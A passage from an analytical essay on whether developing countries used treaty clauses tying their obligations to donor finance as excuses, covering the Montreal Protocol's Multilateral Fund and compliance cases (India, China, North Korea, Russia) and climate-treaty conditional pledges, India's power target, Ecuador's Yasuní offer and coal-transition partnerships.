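| Defence | 650 | 190 | The country is in breach but can plead missing finance, and the parties decide |
| True condition, all or nothing | None until donors pay in full | 0 | No breach, even if it had cut nothing |
| True condition, in proportion to payment | 790 | 50 | The country is in breach by 50 tonnes |

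The all-or-nothing version would be a bad deal for donors, who could pay 99% of their pledges and still have no right to any cuts. The proportional version is fairer and fits the phrase "the extent to which" in Article 4.7, but someone would have to work out each country's adjusted limit.

The Montreal Protocol provides a defence, but the parties would disagree about the 50 tonnes. A strict donor could say that the country had not taken all practicable steps, so its whole defence should fail. A more lenient reading would let the parties treat the two amounts separately, perhaps by allowing more time for the 140 tonnes and asking for a plan to deal with the 50. The parties could choose either response because they are free to decide what "appropriate action" to take.

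The calculation also assumes that the country receives the same share of its money as the fund does. Duval reports that by October 1994 the Multilateral Fund had received $216 million of the $393 million pledged since 1991, or 55%, but had paid out only $25 million, about 6% of the pledges. Officials blamed both late contributions and administrative problems in approving projects. The release procedure could cover both problems, because it concerns whether the financial arrangements were adequate, but a claim of material breach could rest only on the contributions that donors had failed to make.

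Nobody could do this calculation under the climate convention, because the treaty has no equivalent of the 650 tonnes or the $50 million. A country's NDC does give some figures. If Bangladesh received 60% of the $90.23 billion it wants for the conditional part of its plan, and each tonne cost the same to cut, the money would pay for about 35 million of the 58 million tonnes it has offered to cut. Bangladesh would then presumably have to make best efforts to cut those 35 million tonnes, and could leave the rest until more money came.

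## What developing countries did under the Montreal Protocol

Twenty-six developing countries belonged to the Montreal Protocol when its parties met in London in June 1990. By November 1992, 52 had the ten-year delay the treaty gives Article 5 parties, according to *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* (1992), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. By 1997 the Multilateral Fund had allocated money for projects in over 100 countries, as the magazine's *Widening the gap* reported. Getu (2012) counts 196 parties by May 2009, almost every country, in *Accommodating the Interests of Developing Countries in the Climate Change Regime*.

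These counts use slightly different definitions, but developing-country membership clearly doubled within two and a half years of London and then roughly doubled again. More than two years after the parties had agreed on the Fund, some countries were still outside the treaty. UNEP's *Report of the Fourth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1992) lists delegations from 25 such states, including Colombia, Pakistan and Tanzania.

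### Four reasons to join

The 1987 treaty already included two things that might have attracted developing countries, the ten-year delay and the ban on trade with non-members. In the wording UNEP reproduces, the original parties promised only to "facilitate" subsidies, aid and credits. The London meeting added the Fund, along with the recipient-side condition and the release procedure. If the delay and the trade ban had been enough, more countries should have joined before London. But the Protocol had been in force for only 18 months by then, and some of the countries that joined later would probably have done so anyway.

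Because of the delay, joining demanded little at first. Down To Earth put India's consumption of ozone-depleting substances in 1991 at about 10 grams per person, when an Article 5 party could use up to 300 grams of the original chemicals during the grace period. India could therefore have joined in 1987 and increased its use many times over without breaking any limit, but it stayed out, as did China. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, concludes that extra time was not enough for most developing countries while the treaty left it unclear how they would get help.

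The trade ban affected countries differently depending on whether they made their own chemicals. A country that imported all its CFCs risked losing its supply if it stayed outside the protocol. India and China could supply themselves, and DeSombre points out that they could also have supplied others, creating a rival trading bloc that would have made the ban much less of a threat. Mexico was the only developing country with its own production that signed at the start.

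This suggests that the Fund and the trade ban reinforced each other. Once the Fund had brought in the large producers, small importers had few suppliers left outside the treaty. The timing also fits, because the ban on exporting CFCs to non-members took effect in January 1993, when many countries were deciding whether to join. Governments probably took the threat of restrictions seriously, since Victor found that 22 states outside the treaty had submitted data to show that they met its limits and so should be exempt. The Implementation Committee accepted 13 of these requests.

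Victor attributes the high membership among developing countries mainly to the trade sanctions and the Fund, while DeSombre gives most of the credit to the Fund. Neither lists the release procedure as a cause. DeSombre describes the conditional clause in the 1992 biodiversity convention as going further than the ozone treaty, although the ozone treaty had contained a very similar clause for two years. That a specialist writing in 2000 could overlook this clause suggests it played little part in the treaty's first decade.

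The slow ratification of the London amendment also suggests that governments did not value the condition highly. The amendment contained both the condition and the permanent rules on finance, but an interim fund could start work without it. At the Copenhagen meeting, the acting president complained that the amendment had taken effect late because too few countries had ratified it in time. By then the interim fund had approved 60 projects. By September 1999, 136 of the Protocol's 170 parties had ratified the amendment. North Korea joined the Protocol in January 1995 but ratified the amendment only in June 1999, according to UNEP's *Decision XXVI/15*. Governments that valued the legal protection highly would presumably have ratified faster, although slow parliaments and small ministries could also explain the delay.

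| Possible cause | When it began | Countries it was most likely to move | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay | 1987 | Countries that used little but expected to use more | India and China stayed out despite it |
| Ban on trade with non-members | 1987, with exports banned from 1993 | Countries that imported their CFCs | Large producers could supply themselves |
| Multilateral Fund | Agreed in 1990, operating from 1991 | Producers and others facing high conversion costs | Some countries stayed out for years afterwards |
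| Release procedure | Agreed in 1990, in force from 1992 | Countries that doubted the money would come | Few ratified it quickly, and studies of why countries joined rarely mention it |

Membership figures cannot show how much the condition influenced India's and China's decisions to join, because both countries were offered the money and the condition together in London. The condition may have mattered to those two governments, which had fought for it, and very little to the hundred or so that joined later. The Fund and the trade ban are enough to explain why most of these later members joined.

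### Unpaid contributions and India's threat to leave

Donors soon gave developing countries reasons to complain. Down To Earth reported that France, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were behind with their 1991 and 1992 payments at the time of the Copenhagen meeting in November 1992. They and some other Western countries also wanted to merge the ozone fund into the Global Environment Facility (GEF), where donors had more influence. The United States criticised them for it, although it had opposed a separate fund two years earlier.

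The chairman of the Fund's Executive Committee told the meeting that without more money its work "would be totally blocked", and that parties that wanted to avoid paying should say so openly. The parties made the Fund permanent and agreed to review it in 1995.

The chairman also reported that the Committee had approved national phase-out programmes for nine developing countries. Most of these countries had volunteered to give up the chemicals on the same schedule as rich countries, about a decade before they had to. He said they had done so because they believed the Fund's money was available. This does not fit the idea that the condition was an excuse. The early promise of finance led some governments to offer more than the treaty required, and the arrears put those offers at risk.

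According to Duval, India threatened in October 1994 to leave the Protocol unless developed countries would "honor their commitments", when donors still owed $177 million of their pledges since 1991. Under the treaty's withdrawal rules, India could not have given notice before September 1996 or left before September 1997. It would then have faced the trade ban and lost its claim on the Fund. The threat was therefore a way to put pressure on donors, and India could make it without relying on the recipient-side condition.

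Payments improved. By the end of 1995, according to Victor, all the major donors had paid their shares. The arrears had fallen to $119 million, or 22% of agreed contributions, and Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed half of that. India's threat may have helped, but many other governments and the Fund itself were also complaining.

India stayed in the treaty, although it received far less than it had asked for. Down To Earth's *Protocol prattles* (1995) reports that in 1994 India put the cost of replacing the chemicals in its large and medium-sized industries at $2 billion. By June 1997 it had received $43 million for 138 projects, about 2% of its estimate, and had passed $30 million on to industry. This does not prove that the Fund had failed India, since India did not need to spend the whole $2 billion by 1997. That year its environment minister, Saifuddin Soz, complained that lack of finance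 was stopping firms from converting and that the promised transfer of technology had not happened. The government still expected to phase out CFCs on time, even though it had a plausible complaint and a treaty clause to support it.

### China's refrigerators

In 1996, China's environment agency announced that it was drawing up a strategy to eliminate ozone-depleting chemicals, while state planners were aiming for a 30% increase in refrigerators that used CFCs. According to Duval, the government estimated that removing CFCs from refrigerator production would cost $260 million and said it could not meet its commitments without more funding and technology. The estimate was more than half of the $500 million the parties had budgeted for all developing countries from 1994 to 1996.

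Critics of the condition could cite this episode with some justification. China was expanding an industry that it knew it would have to convert, while asking others to pay for the conversion. It did something similar with halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. DeSombre reports that in 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. By 1999 it made 90% of the world's halons.

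The treaty's ten-year delay allowed this expansion, and the Fund's rules at first rewarded it. The finance condition had little to do with it, since China did not yet have a limit it could ask to be released from. In response, the Executive Committee refused to pay for converting plants built after the summer of 1995. To get money for closing or converting a plant, a country also had to show that its total consumption of the chemical was falling.

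In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million, in instalments over about a decade, to close their CFC production. China shut nearly all of its remaining production in July 2007, and India stopped in August 2008. Both kept small exceptions for medical inhalers. The two countries that had complained most forcefully about money finished ahead of the 2010 deadline, after donors had paid for a large part of the work. This fits the view that developing countries used their complaints as leverage, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the two governments had meant to comply all along if someone paid.

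### The 1995 review and the limits that followed

In Copenhagen, rich countries moved their deadline for phasing out CFCs from 2000 to 1996. If developing countries' ten-year delay had run from the new date, they would have had to phase them out by 2006. Tolba wanted the parties to link the new controls in developing countries to the 1995 review of finance and technology, and they agreed. At the review, the parties kept the London schedule, so the deadline for developing countries stayed at 2010.

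The review therefore gave developing countries up to four more years to phase out CFCs. They did not have to prove that any particular project lacked money or admit that they were failing to comply. The extra time was probably the most useful thing they got from the link between finance and duties in the treaty's first decade. But it came from a collective decision about the timetable, which did not excuse any country from a limit already in force.

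The parties also began to ask more of developing countries. In 1995 the Article 5 parties accepted a freeze on methyl bromide, a crop pesticide, and in 1997 a full phase-out by 2015, with $25 million a year in 1998 and 1999 for work on alternatives. They complained at meeting after meeting that their efforts depended on donors paying, as Duval notes, but kept agreeing to new limits.

The first real limit on CFCs, a freeze at each Article 5 party's average for 1995 to 1997, took effect in July 1999. Some large producers had increased their use beforehand. India's use of ozone-depleting substances rose from 10,300 tonnes in 1991 to about 17,000 in 1995. Shortly before the freeze, Malaysia said it would have to delay its planned CFC phase-out until it received more money. DeSombre, writing at about this time, thought it an open question whether the large producers would ever stop, and at what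 price.

As a rough estimate, developing countries cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by at least 70% between the mid-1990s and about 2007. According to Getu, the treaty had by then cut the production and consumption of these substances by 95%, though Getu gives no separate figure for developing countries. Down To Earth puts world consumption in 1986 at about 1.16 million tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does, and a 95% cut from that level leaves about 58,000 tonnes. Developing countries were using about 210,000 tonnes in the mid-1990s, if Down To Earth is right that projects covering 84,000 tonnes made up 40% of their consumption. The 70% estimate is a minimum because it assumes that developing countries accounted for all the remaining use in 2007.

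This large reduction came three years before the 2010 deadline. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that the condition gave recipients a standing excuse not to comply, at least in a treaty where the money was mostly arriving. It is much weaker evidence of what they would have done without the money, because donors never stopped paying for long enough to test that.

### Whether anyone has used the release procedure

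The most detailed accounts of the treaty's compliance system mention no notice under Article 5(6). Victor reviewed the Implementation Committee's work from its creation in 1990 to the end of 1995 and described none. Duval presented the procedure in 1999 as an option for developing countries and mentioned no case of its use. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), which covers the Committee's meeting that July, mentions none either. These accounts cover the years between 1999 and 2026 less well, so an isolated notice remains possible, though a pattern of countries using the procedure to escape their obligations would be much harder to miss.

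The silence during the first nine years means little, because before July 1999 an Article 5 party had almost no obligations to be released from beyond the generous ceiling on consumption per person and the duty to report data. The worst shortfall in the Fund's early history, in 1994, came almost five years before the freeze, and most of the missing money had arrived by the time the limits began to apply. The ten-year delay in effect protected countries from late payment, as the condition was meant to do.

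Since 1999, countries in difficulty have also had the easier option of reporting themselves and agreeing on a plan of action with dates for getting back within their limits. They usually keep their access to the Fund while they carry out the plan. A government that mainly wants time and money can therefore get both without accusing donors whose votes it would need under the release procedure.

Several developing countries that came before the Committee in 2026 for apparently exceeding a limit, including Zambia, Sri Lanka and Uganda, cleared themselves by correcting their data. Zambia had reported consuming about 858,000 tonnes of HFCs, measured by their warming effect, when its limit was about 700,000. It then found that it had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, and the corrected figure was within the limit.

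Saint Vincent and the Grenadines exceeded its limit in 2024, consuming 45,975 tonnes of HFCs against a limit of 25,280. Its economy depends on tourism, and demand for cooling was growing fast. It first proposed to return to compliance by 2035, but the parties rejected this as far too slow. In 2025 it restricted imports to about 68% below its 2024 consumption and met its limit, although it had not yet submitted its HFC plan to the Fund. The restriction left too little gas to service equipment, so it raised its import quota for 2026 and now promises to comply by 2027.

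Saint Vincent made cuts before the Fund had approved and paid for its plan, although it could have argued that it should not have to act until then. One small island is not much evidence, but its government evidently did not treat the lack of an approved project as permission to do nothing.

### North Korea

North Korea has come closest to using missing finance as an excuse. In 2019 it exceeded its limits for HCFCs. UNEP's *Decision XXXII/6* records its plan to return to compliance by cutting consumption from 72.27 tonnes, weighted by ozone damage, to 58 in 2021 and 33.2 in 2023. It kept to the plan in 2020 and 2022 but not in 2021 or 2023, and in 2024 it exceeded the treaty's own limits.

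After several warnings, the parties suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea at their meeting in Nairobi in the first week of November 2025 (UNEP, *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, 2025). They had never before suspended any of a country's rights under the treaty. The practical effect was probably small, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021.

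North Korea replied in December 2025 that its reductions had always depended on equipment and technology that it had not received. In July 2026 one of its diplomats in Thailand said that UN Security Council sanctions had blocked the help North Korea was due as an Article 5 party, and that it could not comply until they were lifted. UNEP and the UN's industrial development agency confirmed that the sanctions had ended all their projects in the country.

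This is the argument of Article 5(5) almost word for word, yet North Korea does not seem to have used the release procedure to make it. If it had sent a notice under Article 5(6) before November 2025, the parties would have had to decide whether the finance was adequate before they could punish North Korea. It made the argument only after the suspension, and UNEP describes the Committee as continuing the case under the ordinary procedure.

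It is also unclear whether a notice would have succeeded. The Fund had approved $22.9 million for North Korea by the time of an earlier breach, and donors had not refused to pay since then, but another part of the UN had made it illegal to deliver the help. Article 5(6) does not require any donor to be at fault, but donors could answer that a country under sanctions for its nuclear weapons programme has itself to blame. North Korea had also not asked for the information and training that UNEP could still provide under the sanctions, so it would be hard for it to claim that it had taken all practicable steps.

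The Secretariat told the Committee that the situation had no precedent. The Committee asked it to summarise how the sanctions would affect a new plan of action, and to look into holding an online workshop with North Korean officials. The members took the claim seriously enough to investigate it, but did not recommend lifting the suspension. In the one prominent case where a country blamed missing help, it still faced the toughest penalty the parties had ever imposed.

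### Countries that had no such excuse

The treaty classed Russia, Belarus and Ukraine as developed countries, so unlike developing countries they had no ten-year delay, no claim on the Multilateral Fund and no release procedure. They had to give up CFCs by January 1996, like the United States and Germany, and were expected to contribute to the Fund.

Russia, Belarus and Ukraine could not comply in 1996. The Soviet Union had joined the Protocol in 1988 as a major producer, and its economy and government then collapsed. In 1995 the three countries, together with Bulgaria and Poland, asked for five more years. They wanted to put the request directly to the meeting of the parties, but it went to the Implementation Committee, which treated it as each country's report that it expected not to comply. Victor describes how the Committee separated Poland and Bulgaria, which looked as if they might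 comply in 1996 after all, from the other three. It told Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to produce detailed plans, and sent the first versions back as inadequate.

The GEF provided the money, but it would not approve further projects until the Committee and the parties had endorsed each country's plan. The parties also decided that payments should depend on settling any later questions with the Committee. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its baseline data, even for estimates, but supplied the data once the Committee needed them to approve the plan.

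Russia was still running seven CFC factories illegally in 1997, according to Down To Earth. It had asked for $40–50 million to close them, re-employ the workers and build plants to make substitutes. The UN cut this to $27 million, of which four donors had pledged $15.5 million. Production stopped at the end of 2000, after donors raised the rest.

These three countries did not have the recipient-side condition as an excuse, but they did no better at meeting their deadlines than countries that did, and they too waited for foreign money. This weakens the critics' case that the condition is the main reason poorer countries miss deadlines, though the comparison is rough because few Article 5 parties were going through anything like the end of the Soviet Union. Poland and Bulgaria had the same legal position as Russia but seemed likely to need much less help, which suggests that a country's resources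 mattered more than its rights under the treaty.

Russia's case helps to explain why developing countries have not needed the release procedure. Russia got extra time and outside finance simply by admitting that it would fail to comply. In return, it had to accept close supervision and limits on its CFC exports, to which it objected strongly.

In 1994 the parties decided to cut off funding to countries that did not report their baseline data within a year of the Fund approving their national programme. Mauritania sent in its overdue figures once it stood to lose its funding, which shows that a donor-side condition could get a country to comply when the task was easy. The threat did not cover the annual reports that every party had to submit, and by 1995 about half of all parties had failed to report for 1993. Victor suggested extending the threat to annual data, with a grace period of two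 or three years.

Reporting has since become almost universal. By July 2026 every party had reported for every year up to 2023, and only Armenia had not reported for 2024. For three decades the Fund had paid for national ozone offices and training, so threats can explain only part of the improvement.

### Hidden production in China

The most serious known breach by companies in a developing country took place in secret. All parties had to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year since about 2012, when they should have been falling. A study the following year traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

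China had accepted $150 million from the Fund to close its CFC industry, and its own law banned CFC-11. Small foam makers had apparently gone back to using it because it was cheaper than the alternatives. China did not blame a lack of international finance. It inspected factories and prosecuted some of the firms, and by 2019 global emissions of CFC-11 had fallen sharply.

Critics of the condition are right that a country can accept funding and still fail to meet its obligations, but the wording of Article 5(5) made no difference to this breach. The producers needed no excuse while their actions were undetected, and once scientists had discovered them, nobody would have believed an excuse about finance. Better monitoring would have done more to prevent the breach than a stricter clause.

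Something similar may be happening with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Reported emissions dropped substantially around 2014, but atmospheric measurements did not show the same fall. NRDC, an American environmental group, cites studies suggesting that eastern and northern China could account for 20–50% of the gap, which would leave at least half unexplained or due to emissions elsewhere.

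The parties have responded by paying for more atmospheric monitoring. In 2026 the Fund's Executive Committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects and another $1.8 million to keep three other planned stations running.

### The money and the limits now

The Fund has kept growing, from $540 million budgeted for 1997–1999 to $965 million agreed for 2024–2026, a record at the time. The United States still had a seat on the Executive Committee in 2026, despite withdrawing from international climate efforts. At one meeting that year, the Committee approved projects worth more than $111 million.

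The results for HCFCs are good so far. By the latest figures given to the Implementation Committee in July 2026, consumption in the countries the Fund supports was 35.9% of the baseline, and the Fund's secretariat expected those countries as a group to meet the 2025 limit of 32.5%. Plans the Fund has approved will remove 85.6% of the baseline. The remaining 14.4% includes some of the uses that are harder to eliminate, and nearly all of it must be phased out by 2030.

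Cutting HFCs will be a harder test of the arrangement. After the 2024 freeze, most Article 5 parties must cut their use by 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2040, before the final step in 2045. Many are still preparing their first plans for the Fund, and in 2026 the Executive Committee was still working out how to pay for the next stage.

The Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 has to cover the work for the first of those cuts. When donors fell behind on their contributions in 1994, developing countries had almost five years before their first limit on CFCs. If donors fall behind in 2027, the HFC freeze will have been in force for three years and the first cut will be only two years away. A country that did not receive its funding would then have a much stronger reason to send the notice that Article 5(6) allows.

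## What developing countries did under the climate treaties

Developing countries first used Article 4.7 of the climate convention to resist new duties. At the first conference of the convention's parties, held in Berlin in spring 1995, governments agreed that rich countries' commitments were inadequate and opened talks on stronger ones. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for developing countries. Governments reaffirmed only the existing duties under Article 4.1, which they promised to advance "taking into account" Articles 4.3, 4.5 and 4.7, which cover finance, technology and the link between support and action.

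The talks led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, whose Article 10 repeats the Berlin formula almost word for word. An earlier draft would have let developing countries volunteer for emissions limits, but India, China and others objected, and the chairman dropped the article on the last night. A year later Argentina, which was hosting the annual conference, tried to put voluntary commitments on the agenda, but other developing countries blocked it.

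The exemption for developing countries helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, which it never ratified. In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that set new limits for rich countries without also setting new commitments for developing ones in the same period.

Article 4.7 probably did little to win developing countries their exemption. They had a simpler argument that under the convention, rich countries were to go first, and most of them had not yet cut their emissions. That argument would have worked just as well if finance had been generous. Finance was not generous, however, as the Global Environment Facility had received about $2 billion in 1994 to cover three years of work on every kind of global environmental problem. Developing countries would have refused anyway, but citing Article 4.7 let them also complain about money.

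### Paired promises from Bali to Cancún

By the 2007 conference in Bali, developing countries' emissions had grown so much that exempting these countries again was unrealistic. Developing countries agreed to consider "nationally appropriate mitigation actions", which technology, finance and capacity-building would support and enable. The draft required the actions, but not the support, to be measurable, reportable and verifiable. India had that phrase moved to the end of the sentence, so that it arguably covered both. The United States rejected the change, then gave way after being criticised from the floor by other delegations.

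Developing countries used the recipient-side condition more productively in Bali than in Berlin, where they had cited missing support as a reason to promise nothing new. In Bali they offered to act, but wanted other countries to be able to check the money as closely as the emissions.

The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 sorted developing countries' actions by who paid for them. Actions that needed foreign support would be listed in a registry alongside that support and would face international checks. Countries would do their own checks on the actions they funded and report the results. The conference only took note of the Accord, but governments adopted most of its content in Cancún in 2010. The registry matched few actions with donors.

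In early 2010, countries submitted their targets for 2020. China offered to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% from the 2005 level. It called this voluntary and said it would act in accordance with the convention, "in particular Article 4, paragraph 7". Brazil cited the same provision. South Africa offered to cut emissions to 34% below its projection for 2020, but the extent of the cut depended on finance, technology and capacity-building from developed countries.

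China later reported a cut of about 48%, more than it had promised. It had earned money by selling carbon credits to rich countries, but most of the improvement came from policies it had adopted for its own economic and energy reasons. South Africa's emissions in 2020 were also within the range it had offered, although a stagnant economy, failing coal plants and the pandemic explain much of that result. Neither case shows that the condition the two countries attached to their targets had any effect.

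### The first plans under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, the condition moved from the treaty into each country's own plan, or NDC. Pauw and colleagues give the fullest account of the first round of plans. They coded the 168 NDCs submitted by June 2019 with a single set of categories to compare plans that differed widely in scope and detail. They counted a plan as conditional if any part of it depended on any kind of support.

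By that test, 136 of the 168 plans (81%) were conditional. Pauw and colleagues found that countries asked for capacity-building in 113 of them, finance to cut emissions in 110, technology in 109 and finance to adapt to climate change in 79. The least developed countries and small island states, which are least able to fund their own plans, were more likely than others to attach conditions.

Many conditions are vague, which causes trouble for both sides. A government might write that a target depends on "adequate international support" without naming a sum, a date or the measures the money would buy. A donor cannot know when it has met such a condition, and the country can't easily show that the donor has failed to meet it.

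The costs also exceeded what donors had promised. According to Climate Strategies, developed countries' $100 billion a year would have covered only about 23% of the cost of the partly conditional plans, even if all of it had been spent on them. That implies a total cost of roughly $435 billion a year.

South Africa ($1,380.5 billion), India ($834 billion) and Ethiopia ($150 billion) accounted for 78% of all the costs that countries reported for cutting their emissions. The other countries reported about $670 billion in total, and eighteen of them each reported less than $1 billion. Donors could therefore have paid for many small countries' plans in full at a modest cost, even though they could not have paid for every country's plan.

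Donors did not limit support to countries that made their climate plans conditional on it. Between 2013 and 2016, 133 countries received support for cutting emissions, more than the 110 that later made their plans conditional on it. For adaptation, 134 countries received support and 79 made it a condition.

### What the conditions are worth in later plans

Countries relied less on conditions in the next round of plans. The World Resources Institute's *The State of Nationally Determined Contributions* (2023) compared the plans in force at the end of 2021 with the original ones. The number that were entirely conditional fell from 50 to 34, while the number with at least some unconditional element rose from 103 to 123. If the condition were mainly an excuse, governments would have had little reason to drop it, especially when rich countries were late with the $100 billion.

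Some of the new unconditional promises were weak, however. WRI found that 18 of the plans that improved on their predecessors still promised smaller emissions cuts than were likely without any new policy. A government can make a target this weak unconditional without committing itself to any new policy.

Counts for the latest round are still partial. Climate Policy Initiative's *The investment-aligned NDC 3.0* examined the first 18 new plans from developing countries, submitted by the end of May 2025. Fifteen mentioned a need for international support, but only seven put a figure on it. The proportion asking for help therefore seems to have changed little since 2019, and many requests are still vague. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new plans, according to a draft text from the COP31 climate conference published by the UNFCCC. The draft put developing countries' costed needs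 at $455–584 billion a year until 2030. This includes measures they would pay for themselves, so it overstates what they want from donors.

The UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covers 64 of the new plans. Among the measures that the UN classes as both cheap and effective, countries most often said they needed support for solar power, planting forests and reducing deforestation. A solar farm that is cheap over 25 years still has to be paid for at the start, and a government that borrows at 15% may find it unaffordable. That is one answer to critics of the condition who might ask why anyone should pay for cheap measures.

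The conditional parts of countries' pledges add little to the world's total emissions cuts. A UN update in November 2025 covered 113 parties with about 69% of 2019 emissions. If these parties carried out their pledges in full, their emissions would fall to 31.4 billion tonnes in 2035, 14% below 2019, according to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025). The unconditional parts alone would cut emissions by 10%, as allAfrica's *Global Emissions Could Fall 12 Percent By 2035 Under Current Climate Pledges* reported. The difference is about 1.5 billion tonnes a year. Carbon Brief's *New climate pledges need 'quantum leap' in ambition to deliver Paris goals* and the Mail & Guardian give similar estimates from UNEP, made in 2024 and 2025 respectively.

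| Estimate | Year of the cuts | What the conditional parts would add (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 2030 | About 3 |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2030 | About 2 |
| UN update, November 2025 (113 parties) | 2035 | About 1.5 |
| PBL, June 2026 | 2035 | About 1.7, converted from percentages |

World emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Even if every country carried out its conditional and unconditional promises, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the lowest path that could still bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, and 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C. These figures come from UNEP's summary of its latest assessment, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Paying for all the conditional promises would therefore close about a tenth of the gap to the 1.5°C path and a fifth of the gap to the 2°C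 path.

The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement may have mattered at least as much as the conditional pledges. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that, after the withdrawal, the UN's October 2026 estimate of the cut by 2035 was only 6%. The November 2025 update had put it at about 12%, so the expected cut shrank by roughly 3.3 billion tonnes a year. If the withdrawal explains most of that change, it reduced the expected cut by about as much as the conditional pledges would add, or more. The comparison is rough, because UNEP used other methods in the same month and projected a cut of 11–15% from 2025 levels.

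### India's power target

India's first NDC, submitted in October 2015, included a target of getting 40% of its power capacity from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030. India tied this target to "transfer of technology and low cost international finance", including money from the Green Climate Fund, a UN fund for developing countries. It estimated that the whole plan would need at least $2.5 trillion.

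India reached 40% in November 2021, nine years early. In 2022 it raised the target to 50%, again with the help of foreign finance and technology, and it passed that level in mid-2025.

India did so mostly without the finance it had asked for. Climate Policy Initiative estimates that Indian sources supplied more than four-fifths of the country's green investment at the end of the 2010s. Development banks and the German government lent money for solar parks and transmission lines, and foreign companies invested because they expected a profit. The Green Climate Fund contributed little compared with what India needed. Much of the technology was cheap Chinese solar panels, which Indian developers bought on the open market, so no rich government had to transfer it.

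India therefore could have blamed a lack of finance for missing its first target, but it met the target without much help. This suggests that the condition was unnecessary, at least once solar power became cheap. A donor that had paid for the whole target would have added very little solar power beyond what India would have built anyway. In 2015 the government could not have been sure how far prices would fall, so it may have asked for help in good faith. Its decision to renew the condition in 2022, after meeting the first target, is harder to justify.

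The target was also easier to meet than it sounds because it measured capacity, and a solar farm produces much less electricity over a year than a coal plant of the same capacity. When non-fossil sources passed 50% of India's capacity, they produced about a quarter of its electricity, and the country was still building coal plants. A target to close coal plants would have been a stronger test of whether India would act without finance. According to UNDP, India had not submitted its next plan by the end of 2025.

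### An offer that lapsed in Ecuador

Most conditional targets under the Paris Agreement are for 2030 or 2035, so few have formally expired. The clearest example of a conditional offer that lapsed predates the agreement and was never part of an NDC. In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under the Yasuní national park in the Amazon if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The UN's development agency set up a trust fund to hold the contributions.

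By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.5 percent of the target. Correa cancelled the offer and blamed the rest of the world for failing Ecuador. The state oil company began pumping in 2016.

Ecuador carried out its threat, so the threat was credible. It did not work as leverage because donors gained too little from leaving this one field's oil in the ground to pay for it, and they feared similar offers from other oil producers. Some critics doubted that Correa had ever meant to leave it there, since the government had been preparing to drill while it was still raising money.

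In August 2023, ten years after the government was unwilling to give up the oil income, about 59% of Ecuador's voters chose to stop drilling in the area, with no foreign payment on offer. The government has been slow to carry out the decision, but the vote makes it hard to argue that Ecuador could not afford to leave the oil alone.

### Kenya and Indonesia take on more of the cost

In 2015, Kenya offered to bring its emissions to 30% below its projection for 2030, but made the whole target conditional on support. Its updated plan of December 2020 raised the target to 32% and committed Kenya to paying 21% of the cost itself. The plan did not separate the measures Kenya would take unconditionally from those that depended on support, so it would be hard to say afterwards which ones Kenya had been obliged to carry out.

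Indonesia made a smaller change. In 2022 it raised its unconditional target from 29% to 31.89% below projected emissions, and its target with support from 41% to 43.2%. The part that depended on support shrank slightly, from 12 to 11.31 percentage points. Indonesia was now pledging unconditionally at least some of the cuts it had earlier offered only in return for support.

These changes could mean that the countries had become richer, that clean energy had become cheaper, or that the countries had understated what they could do in their first plans. The last would support the worry that countries hold back cheap measures to attract funding. But a government determined to get paid for those measures would presumably have kept them conditional.

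### Putting a price on coal closures

From 2021, some rich countries tried to turn vague conditions into specific deals. In a Just Energy Transition Partnership, a group of donors offers one country finance, and the country commits to moving away from coal faster. The first three partnerships were with South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam.

| | South Africa | Indonesia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
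| Announced | November 2021 | November 2022 | December 2022 |
| Initial offer | $8.5 billion | $20 billion, half of it private | $15.5 billion, half of it private |
| What the country would do | Speed up the shift from coal and aim for the lower part of its 2030 emissions range | Limit power-sector emissions to 290 million tonnes in 2030; get 34% of its electricity from renewables | Limit power-sector emissions to 170 million tonnes in 2030; keep coal capacity to 30.2 gigawatts; get 47% of its electricity from renewables |

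The packages specified a sum and a set of actions, which most NDCs do not, but the sum was far below the cost. South Africa's investment plan called for about $98 billion over five years, and Indonesia's for about $97 billion by 2030. Most of the money came as loans. Grants made up about 4% of South Africa's original package, so the country would have to repay nearly all of what it received. The donors were paying part of the cost of borrowing, which is far less than the "agreed full incremental costs" in Article 4.3 of the convention.

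South Africa soon fell behind on closing coal plants. It shut the Komati plant in October 2022, with $497 million from the World Bank to convert the site and help the local economy. Then the worst power cuts in its history made further closures politically impossible, and the state utility decided to keep three other old plants open until 2030. More concessional loans would have helped build replacements but would not have ended the shortage in time.

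When Indonesia's government worked out the details of its plan in 2023, it left a large gap by excluding the coal plants that nickel smelters and other factories run for themselves, which were growing quickly. In 2025 the state utility's new ten-year plan still included 6.3 gigawatts of new coal. At the end of that year the government also abandoned a plan to close the Cirebon-1 coal plant almost seven years early. The Asian Development Bank had been working on the deal since 2022, so a lack of interested lenders does not explain the decision. The government argued that the plant was efficient and still had a long life ahead.

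### What happened when the United States left

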